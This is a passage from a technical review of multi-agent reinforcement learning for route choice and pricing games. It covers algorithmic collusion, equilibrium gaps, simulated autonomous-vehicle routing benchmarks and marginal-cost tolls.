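Carissimo and colleagues attribute collusion to the learners' designers. They argue that competing designers would not choose the settings that produce strong cycles, so such cycles in a market would be evidence that the designers had coordinated. But if the designers all used the same software with its default settings, their learners would have matching learning rates without any agreement.

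### Q-learning in Cournot games

Similar results exist for Cournot games, which are mathematically equivalent to the game between controllers on linear networks. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learning firms generally learned to collude, although usually not fully. They emphasise that this happened without communication or a punishment mechanism. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a later experiment with a similar outcome, in which two firms faced randomly varying demand.

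Roman and Turrini's actor-critic controllers, by contrast, reportedly came close to the equilibrium cost. Whether the equilibrium prediction holds may therefore depend on the learning method, even in essentially the same game.

Learners' memory can matter as much as their algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* analyzes repeated Cournot games theoretically and shows that learners that observe the previous period's price can learn the stage equilibrium. Learners with certain richer kinds of memory never learn it, but may learn collusive equilibria instead.

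### Objections from exploration and feedback

Many economists doubt that results like these would hold outside simulations, partly because the simulated learners explore purely at random. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners in price competition do not collude if they explore enough. According to Carissimo and colleagues, Abada and Lambin (2023) removed collusion in a pricing game by having sellers explore with the equilibrium price instead of a random one.

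The other objection is that these learners ignore what they would have earned from other choices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that sellers who also updated the values of prices they had not charged ended up at competitive prices, if they did not look ahead, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Banchio and Mantegazza prove for a broad class of algorithms that learners that update all actions at the same speed learn to play only undominated strategies. On Braess's network, the outer routes are only weakly dominated, because a driver alone on one loses nothing. The calculation with β = α still leads to the same result, because exploration keeps putting a few drivers on the outer routes.

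Both objections apply to the routing experiment, where 1% random exploration and feedback from only the chosen route gave the best results. The feedback assumption is harder to defend for road traffic. Navigation apps show current travel times for several routes before a driver sets out, and Carissimo and colleagues found that drivers with such information had an incentive to use it.

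## Deep reinforcement learners in simulated road traffic

The Q-learners on Braess's network each stored three numbers. A deep learner uses a neural network instead, so it can take into account where a vehicle is, when it left and how busy the roads are. Deep learners trained on traffic models that calculate travel times from formulas have come close to the equilibrium that traffic planners compute. In simulators that move every vehicle separately, many learners have failed to settle, though some have become faster than the human drivers around them.

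### Vehicles that share a value network

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games* (Shou, Chen and colleagues, 2022), each vehicle chooses its next link at every junction, based on its position and the time. The vehicles use deep Q-learning, but they are not independent learners, because vehicles in the same group, such as those with a common destination, train one value network on their pooled experience. The network also receives the amount of traffic on the link the vehicle has just entered, as a summary of what the other vehicles are doing.

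In the first test, 50 vehicles reach a fork. Without queues, branch A takes 4 time steps and branch B takes 2, and each can handle two vehicles per step. A conventional iterative method finds an equilibrium with 20 vehicles on A and 30 on B, and an average trip of 13.7 steps. The learners' average oscillates before it also settles at 13.7. In the second test, 90 vehicles form a queue long enough to block the links behind it. Both methods reach an average of 26 steps, with 45 vehicles on each branch. On the larger OW network, which has 13 junctions and 24 links, 20 learning vehicles again match the computed average of about 5.5.

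Average travel time is a weak test of equilibrium here. At the first fork, a simple queue calculation shows that sending 25 vehicles down each branch would change the average by less than 0.1. But branch A would then take two steps longer than branch B, so its drivers would have good reason to switch. The second fork has two branches of equal length and capacity, so vehicles choosing between them at random with equal probability would also split into groups of about 45.

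The last test covers part of upper Manhattan, with 69 junctions and 166 links. In it, 120 learning vehicles share the roads with about 2,100 that do not learn, and an accident blocks a street for about five minutes. The learners' average travel time fell from more than 900 seconds to about 570, and they learned to drive around the accident. Shou and colleagues report only travel time for this network and give no computed equilibrium for comparison.

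### Measuring the gap to equilibrium

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment*, object to average travel time as a test of user equilibrium, because Braess's paradox shows that equilibrium can raise it. They use the relative gap, a standard measure in traffic planning:

relative gap = (total travel time ÷ total if every trip took as long as the fastest route) − 1.

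Current travel times determine which route is fastest. On Pigou's network with a share x of drivers on the variable link, the gap is (1 − x)²/x, which is the drivers' average regret for the round divided by the travel time on the fastest link. The gap is 0 at equilibrium and 0.5 at the social optimum.

Wang and colleagues calculate the travel time on each link from a smooth formula,

travel time = empty-road time × [1 + 0.15 × (traffic ÷ capacity)⁴].

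A link at full capacity is thus 15% slower than an empty one, and at twice its capacity it takes 3.4 times as long.

One comparison method tests selfish learning directly by training a separate learner for each of 1,700 travellers on the OW network. Each learner knows only its origin and destination, chooses a route and receives the negative of its travel time as a reward. The learners use independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They reached a relative gap of 0.0016, meaning they spent on average 0.16% more time than the fastest routes would have taken.

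The convergence theorems for games with a potential function, such as this one, do not cover neural networks, so the result is useful evidence. However, the figure is the smallest gap within 50 steps, averaged over all travellers. It would be the same if 1% of them had trips that were 16% too long and the rest had no gap.

The paper's main method replaces the 1,700 learners with four routers, one for each pair of origin and destination. Each router divides all the traffic for its pair among up to six routes and observes the travel times on all of them. The routers also train independently, and their gap on the same network was 0.0002.

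The routers resemble the controllers in *Fighting for Routes*, except that each earns a reward whenever it reduces the relative gap for its own pair. Without discounting, a router's rewards over an episode add up to minus the final gap. It therefore learns to make the routes in use equally fast, which is generally not how a selfish controller would best divide its traffic. This result shows that deep learning can compute a user equilibrium, but not that selfish controllers would reach it.

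Wang and colleagues also trained 528 routers for the 360,600 travellers in a model of Sioux Falls, and 1,406 routers for Anaheim. The routers' objective in both cities was the social optimum, so the gaps of 0.0017 for Sioux Falls and 0.0009 for Anaheim measure the distance from that optimum. A separate learner for each traveller would have needed more memory than the researchers' graphics card had.

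### Simulating every vehicle

The Manhattan test and all the experiments below use SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source simulator in which each vehicle accelerates, brakes and gives way according to a driving model, and travel times result from these movements. Unlike in a standard routing game, traffic on one link can directly slow traffic on another, for example when vehicles on a side road have to wait for those on the main road. The side-road traffic does not delay the main road equally, and in networks with three or more routes, such one-sided effects generally rule out a potential function.

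*RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) connects SUMO to common learning algorithms. Each round represents a day. All drivers follow a model of human route choice until their choices stabilise. Some then become autonomous vehicles, which drive exactly as before but choose routes with a learning algorithm. Each vehicle picks from a short list of routes before it departs and cannot change its route on the way. Learners can observe the choices of vehicles that left earlier that day.

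Akman and colleagues point out that the human drivers' stable choices are not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. A learner that matches the human travel time therefore may not have reached equilibrium, and one that has a shorter travel time may only have corrected the humans' mistakes.

### Ten learners on two routes

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) uses RouteRL on a network small enough for its equilibria to be known. It has 22 vehicles and two routes, and traffic on the shorter route must give way to traffic on the longer one. Trips average 53.1 seconds if all vehicles take the short route, which is the social optimum, and 65.9 seconds if all take the long one. Both situations are equilibria, because a driver who switched alone would arrive later. The price of anarchy is therefore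 about 1.24, although the paper reports only travel times.

After 200 days of human driving, ten vehicles became learners that tried to shorten their own trips. They trained for about 8,000 days, or 22 years, while the other 12 drivers kept to their routes. Psarou and colleagues compared seven algorithms, running each ten times. Three are independent: deep Q-learning (IQL) and two actor-critic methods (IPPO and ISAC). The other four share information during training. MAPPO and MASAC are versions of the two actor-critic methods with a central critic, while VDN and QMIX combine the learners' value estimates into one estimate for the group.

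The table gives average travel times in seconds after training, for runs that started from the better equilibrium.

| Algorithm | Training | Learners | Human drivers | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | shared | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| IPPO | independent | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| QMIX | shared | 67.9 | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| VDN | shared | 69.1 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| IQL | independent | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
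| MASAC | shared | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| ISAC | independent | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 |

Only MAPPO and IPPO converged, after about 6,000 days, and the average travel time with IPPO was still 8% above the optimum. With the other five algorithms, the learners kept choosing each route about half the time. Travel times were then 1.26 to 1.35 times the optimum, which is worse than the worst equilibrium. With IQL, the average human driver lost about 34 hours over the whole experiment, or 15 seconds a day.

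Starting from the worse equilibrium, MAPPO and IPPO returned to the long route within about 1,000 days. The overall average was again 65.9 seconds, with 69.9 for the learners under IPPO and 62.5 for the humans. The two groups' averages differ even when everyone takes the same route, so gains and losses can only be judged within each group. With IQL, the learners averaged 80.0 seconds and the humans 61.1. IQL's failure to converge hurt only the learners, because the humans were on the road with priority.

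Random variation in traffic cannot explain these failures, because in this experiment SUMO always produced the same travel times for the same route choices. A single learner found the best route with every algorithm tested, but problems began when three to five vehicles learned at once.

The five algorithms that failed all store past experience and train on it repeatedly, while MAPPO and IPPO do not. Stored trips soon become misleading when other learners change their routes, just as the simpler Q-learners' estimates become outdated. This may explain the failures, but Psarou and colleagues did not test it by running the same algorithm with and without stored experience.

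When the human drivers could also change their routes, traffic left the better equilibrium even with the two successful algorithms, and the overall average rose to 70.1 seconds with IPPO and 72.3 seconds with MAPPO.

### Three towns in the URB benchmark

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) provides 29 real road networks for testing such learners, 28 from the region around Paris and one from Ingolstadt in Germany. It reports results for three of them, with 222 to 1,035 drivers. After 200 days, 40% of the drivers became learners, which chose among four routes and trained for 6,000 days. The IQL and IPPO learners trained independently, each to minimise its own travel time, while the MAPPO and QMIX learners trained centrally to minimise the average travel time of all learners.

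The researchers compared these algorithms with three baselines: the human drivers' choices, random choices, and a rule of always taking the route that would be fastest on empty roads. The table shows the learners' average travel time in minutes, from the best of three runs. The human row shows the earlier average for all drivers.

| Route choice | Training | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
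| Human | none | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Fastest on empty roads | none | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Random | none | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| IPPO | independent | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| IQL | independent | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| MAPPO | shared | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| QMIX | shared | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |

Neither independent algorithm beat the human average anywhere. Only QMIX did, and only in St. Arnoult, in two of three runs, with a margin of about two seconds in the best run. Part of this difference could come from which drivers switched, because the human average includes drivers who never became learners. Training QMIX for 20,000 days did not help.

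The empty-road rule did better than every learning algorithm in all three towns. Congestion there was evidently mild enough for a fixed rule that ignores other traffic to work well, so the learners failed at a task easier than finding a complicated equilibrium. When all drivers in St. Arnoult became learners, none of the algorithms beat the empty-road rule either.

Akman and colleagues report travel times, speeds and distances. These results show that the learners chose poorly compared with simple alternatives, but the paper does not report a gap to equilibrium or a ratio to the optimum.

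### Learners that overtook human drivers

Independent deep learners can also shorten their travel times in SUMO. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and turned 377 of them into deep Q-learners. Each learner had its own neural network and trained only on its own experience. The learners trained for 3,000 days while the humans' knowledge stayed fixed, then for another 2,000 days while the humans learned too. Averaged over three runs, travel time fell by 4.57% for selfish learners, rose by 0.70% for human drivers, and fell by 0.96% for all drivers together.

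*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Ingolstadt and Provins, the two towns where no algorithm in the URB benchmark beat the human average. In both towns, selfish learners became faster than the human drivers. In Ingolstadt, where they made up 40% of traffic, they raised the other drivers' travel times by 1.7%. The paper also tests rewards that include the delay a vehicle causes others.

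The way these experiments model human drivers may explain much of the difference. In URB, human drivers always take the route they expect to be fastest, while in the two later examples they choose partly at random and sometimes take a route they expect to be slower. Learners can beat these less consistent drivers by choosing the faster route more often. This could bring traffic closer to user equilibrium, but the travel times alone do not show whether it did.

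The learners also had different information. In URB, they saw which routes earlier vehicles had chosen and had to work out what this meant for travel times. In the 2026 experiment, they received an estimate of each route's travel time from vehicles that had left earlier on the same trip. The routers of Wang and colleagues had the most information, since they observed the travel times on all their routes at every step.

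The number of learners may also affect how well IQL performs. In an Ingolstadt example from *RouteRL*, 20 of 100 drivers became selfish learners, and IQL did best among the algorithms tested. In the URB version of the town, with about 414 learners, IQL did hardly better than random choice. But the two experiments also differ in total traffic and training, so the number of learners is only one possible cause of the difference.

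Slow simulation limits how many such explanations researchers can test. Shou and colleagues trained 20 vehicles on the OW network in about two minutes, but one QMIX run in Ingolstadt took about 152 hours. This helps explain why URB has only three runs per setting. Real traffic would add more noise. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) varies SUMO's random seed so that the same route choices can lead to different travel times, as they do on real roads.

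Checking for equilibrium would take much less time than training. Researchers could rerun a day with one learner on a different route and everyone else on the same routes. Doing this for 414 learners with three alternatives each would take 1,242 simulations, or about 11 hours at the speed of the URB baseline runs in Ingolstadt (about 31 seconds per simulated day). The results would show how much each vehicle could have saved by switching.

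## Learners charged for the delay they cause others

Learners' total travel time can exceed the optimum because they learned badly, or because they learned well under selfish incentives. Changing their rewards can separate the two explanations. If learners settle at a selfish equilibrium, and their total travel time falls to the optimum once their rewards also penalize the delay they cause others, then the excess came from their incentives. If the selfish equilibrium was already optimal and they still failed to reach it, the excess came from poor learning.

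### The charge on Pigou's network

The total travel time on a link with traffic x is x · c(x). A little extra traffic raises this total at the rate

c(x) + x · c′(x).

The first term is the newcomer's own travel time, and the second is the delay they cause everyone already on the link. A selfish driver ignores the second term, so economists propose a toll equal to it, called the marginal-cost toll.

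On Pigou's variable link, the travel time is c(x) = x and the toll is also x. Drivers compare their sum, 2x, with the constant link's travel time of 1, and stop switching to the variable link at x = 1/2, which is the optimum. On any network where each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, the toll turns the drivers' potential function into the social cost, so learners that lower the potential also lower total travel time. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a gap of 4/3 between independent learners and a planner should be addressed with a toll rather than a better optimiser.

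The toll also corrects how many people travel. In an example from *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), people value a trip at anything from 0 to 1, and the only road takes time x. Half of them travel when there is no toll, and the toll reduces this to a third, which is optimal.

If drivers pay w times the delay they cause, a fraction 1/(1 + w) of them settles on the variable link in Pigou's network, and total travel time is lowest at the full toll, w = 1. A tenth of the full toll already removes a third of the excess travel time, but twice the full toll leaves total travel time at 7/9, above the optimal 3/4.

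A controller needs a smaller charge than the drivers' toll, because it already counts the delay among its own vehicles. If two equal controllers paid the full toll on Pigou's network, their combined flow on the variable link would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and the social cost would stay at 7/9. The right charge covers only the delay to the other controller's vehicles, which is x_1 · x_2, and it brings the combined flow to 1/2. Testing this charge would be a natural follow-up to Roman and Turrini's experiment. With linear costs, it should lower the total for two controllers from 155.6 to 150.

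### Six travellers on Braess's network

A small version of Braess's paradox has six travellers and two routes. Each route has one part that takes 10x and another that takes 50 + x, where x is the number of travellers on that part. With three travellers on each route, each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83.

A new connection that takes 10 + x then joins the two 10x parts into a third route. A traveller who switches to it takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 and saves 2. Others follow until they reach an equilibrium in which two travellers use each route and everyone takes 92. The optimum is still 83, so the price of anarchy of this network is about 1.11.

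The charge would stop the first switch, because the switcher saves only 2 while the others lose a net 28. Two travellers on the part that the switcher leaves save 1 each, but three on the part it joins lose 10 each.

Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2001), in *A Multi-Agent Policy-Gradient Approach to Network Routing*, trained routers on this network. At each time step, one router chose a side for each of six data packets, and another decided whether the packets on its side used the new connection. In a run the paper calls typical, the first router learned to send about half the packets each way, and the second learned to avoid the connection. The paper can look new because a copy appeared online in December 2025.

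Tao and colleagues gave every router the same reward, the negative of the total trip time of all arriving packets. They say that the routers learned to avoid behaviour that was individually desirable but bad for the group, but with a shared reward no router had a selfish incentive to overcome. The run shows that learners rewarded for the total can find good routes, but it did not test what selfish routers would learn.

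The routers' average cost was also probably above 83. If the first router in effect tosses a coin for each packet, six packets often split unevenly, and the expected cost is 88.5 per packet. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a single central learner reached 83 after about 240 training episodes. It assigned the travellers one by one and observed where the earlier ones had gone. The researchers assumed that every traveller would obey.

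Rewarding a learner based on everyone's total travel time leads to the same equilibria as charging it for the delay it causes others. The total with a traveller present, minus the total without it, is the traveller's own time plus the delay to others. The total without the traveller does not depend on which route the traveller takes, so subtracting it cannot change which route is best. Researchers call the result a difference reward, and Garrido-Merchán proves the equivalence for any game with a shared reward. In practice the subtraction can help a lot because it removes much of the variation caused by other learners' choices.

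### Q-learners that pay tolls

The broadest test with independent learners is by Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*. Each driver is a Q-learner without a state, like those of Carissimo and colleagues, but adds a toll to its travel time after every trip. If a link's travel time is its empty-road time plus a constant times x^k, the marginal-cost toll is

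toll = k · (travel time − empty-road time).

A driver can therefore calculate the toll from their own delay. When k = 4, as in the standard road formula, a trip that takes 12 minutes instead of 10 has a toll worth 8 minutes.

Ramos and colleagues simulated 15 networks, running each setting 30 times for 10,000 rounds. The table shows how far average travel time ended above the optimum.

| Network | Drivers | Without tolls | With tolls |
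|---|---|---|---|
| Seven enlarged Braess networks, one origin and destination | 4,200 | 5.6% to 21.1% | about 0.01% or less |
| Four enlarged Braess networks, two origin–destination pairs | 4,200 | 2.3% to 33.3% | less than 0.01% |
| OW | 1,700 | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Anaheim | 104,694 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 65,576 | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Sioux Falls | 360,600 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Average of all 15 | | 9.3% | 0.2% |

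The learning method was the same in both columns, so the difference between them is good evidence that selfish incentives caused most of the excess. The large savings come from the Braess networks. The three models of real places had little excess to remove, and tolls removed about half to two thirds of it. Ramos and colleagues say that the drivers without tolls ended close to user equilibrium, but they report only the distance from the optimum, which does not test that claim.

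They also claim to prove that the drivers converge to user equilibrium, and hence to the optimum when they pay tolls. The proof requires every driver to try every route infinitely often. But the exploration rate in round t is μ^t, and with μ = 0.999, the value used on almost every network, a driver makes only about 999 random choices however long learning runs. The learning rate shrinks in the same way, so estimates can settle on wrong values. The theorem therefore does not follow, although the simulations suggest that this much exploration was enough in practice.

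An earlier workshop paper, *Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls*, compared this toll with one that the authority sets before each trip from past traffic. A preset toll can charge drivers for delays they did not cause. In one example, ten drivers use a road and pay 6 each, when the correct toll is 10. The next day only five drivers use it, and each pays 10 instead of 5. On the 13 networks tested, however, both tolls brought travel times to within about 0.04% of the optimum on average.

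### Bad equilibria that survive the charge

A marginal-cost toll makes every equilibrium optimal when each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, but with individual vehicles it guarantees only that the optimum is one of the equilibria. In the example of the four vehicles on the triangle, the total travel time is 10 when all of them go through the third corner, compared with an optimum of 4. If one of the two vehicles whose trips take 3 switched to its direct link, its own time would not change, but the others' combined time would rise by 1. If one of the other two switched, the total would stay at 10. No vehicle gains by switching even when it pays for the delay it causes, so the routing through the third corner is still an equilibrium under the toll.

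Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, calculate that with linear costs this charge, known as the marginal-cost toll, raises the worst-case price of anarchy over all networks from 2.5 to 3. The best toll that uses only information about each link lowers it to about 2.01. They also cite a result that marginal-cost tolls become optimal on any fixed network as the number of vehicles grows, which fits the good results with thousands of drivers.

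*On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) measures the margin by which vehicles prefer such equilibria. This margin is the sum of what each vehicle would lose by switching alone to its optimal route, divided by the total cost. A larger margin gives a better worst-case bound. On the triangle without tolls, the margin is zero, so learners could easily drift away from the bad equilibrium.

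If charged learners miss the optimum, they may therefore have learned badly or reached a bad equilibrium. Measuring exploitability with the charge included would distinguish the two.

### A learning failure on two routes

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* returns to the two-route network on which ten vehicles learn while twelve human drivers keep to the short route. The researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of the learners' routes and found only one equilibrium, with everyone on the short route. Because this equilibrium is also the optimum, selfish incentives cannot explain any excess travel time that remains once the learners have had time to settle.

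To calculate the charge, the researchers rerun each day once per learner, with that learner removed, and record how the others' travel times change. The table shows average travel times in seconds after training. For the charged vehicles, the charge included only delays to other learners.

| Algorithm | Selfish: learners | Selfish: humans | Charged: learners | Charged: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
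| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 56.8 | 50.9 |

UCB (upper confidence bound) favours routes that have been fast or rarely tried, and IDQN is independent deep Q-learning. The average travel time over all 22 vehicles is between 63 and 68 seconds when the learners are selfish and about 54 or 55 seconds when they are charged, close to the optimum of 53.1. Charging for delays to human drivers as well gave similar results, as did adding random variation to the traffic.

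The only equilibrium is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. The selfish vehicles' averages were 1.19 to 1.27 times the optimum because the vehicles failed to learn that equilibrium. The charged vehicles got close to the optimum within about 100 to 400 days, whereas selfish MAPPO vehicles had needed about 6,000 days in the earlier experiment.

The charge probably helps because vehicles on the long route have priority and are barely delayed by the queue they cause. In one sample, a vehicle on the long route delayed another learner by 21 seconds, while neither of the two other vehicles shown delayed it. The charge makes such delays part of the learner's own reward. It also makes rewards much larger, which could speed up learning, and the researchers did not test whether multiplying selfish rewards by a constant would have the same effect.

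The success of this charge may not carry over to other networks. The charge passes each delay through a function that levels off at 1, so a delay of 21 seconds counts as 1 and one of 1.2 seconds as 0.83, and then multiplies the sum by 200. Delaying a single vehicle by 1.2 seconds therefore counts against a learner more than its own travel time for the whole trip. This is harmless where the selfish choice is also best for everyone. On Pigou's network, however, a charge of 200 times the delay would drive almost everyone off the variable link, giving a social cost of 0.995, about as bad as with no charge.

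The paper argues that the charge leaves equilibria unchanged, but its proof assumes that the route that is better for a vehicle is also better for the others. Where this always holds, a toll has no conflict to correct. In the town of St. Arnoult, where equilibrium and optimum differ, the weight was much smaller, at 0.3, and only ten of the 111 vehicles were learners. Charging for delays to all drivers lowered total travel time by 5 seconds out of about 27,500, less than the variation between runs.

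### Charged vehicles among human drivers

In October 2026, Psarou and colleagues tested the charge in Ingolstadt and Provins, where selfish learners had reduced their own travel times at the human drivers' expense. The vehicles learned independently for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. This time the charge was the actual delay each vehicle caused all the others, multiplied by a weight.

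In Ingolstadt, with 40% of vehicles learning and a weight of 0.1, human drivers' travel times were 1.1% higher than before the learners arrived, instead of 1.7% higher with selfish learners. The learners saved 3.8% instead of 3.7%, and all vehicles together saved 0.9% instead of 0.5%. With three seeds, only the benefit to human drivers is clearly larger than the variation between runs, if the two sets of runs are treated as unrelated.

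A weight of 0.2 helped human drivers slightly more but cut the overall saving to about 0.4%. In Provins, a weight of 1 also slowed traffic overall. This is surprising because at that weight each vehicle tries to minimize total travel time minus a part it cannot affect, so its incentives match the social optimum exactly. The learners may have reached a bad equilibrium, or the charge may have been too noisy to learn from, since it adds up small changes in hundreds of trips. Psarou and colleagues did not test these explanations.

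Calculating the charge takes a lot of computation. With about 414 learners in Ingolstadt, 10,000 days of training required 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduced this to about 2.46 million by charging only the 40% of learners whose choices most affected total travel time. That total includes the 800,000 simulations used to identify those learners. With this change, human drivers' travel times rose by 1.25%.

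Charging only some vehicles would give owners good reason to choose a car without the charge. When only the most influential 10% were charged, their trips became 0.2% slower than before the learners arrived, while the selfish learners saved 4.2% of their travel time.

On real roads, nobody can rerun the day without one car to measure the delay it caused. The toll formula of Ramos and colleagues uses the driver's own delay instead, but it works only if everyone on a link is slowed equally and in a known way. At a junction with a priority road, a car can hold up a whole queue without losing any time itself, so the formula would charge its driver almost nothing.
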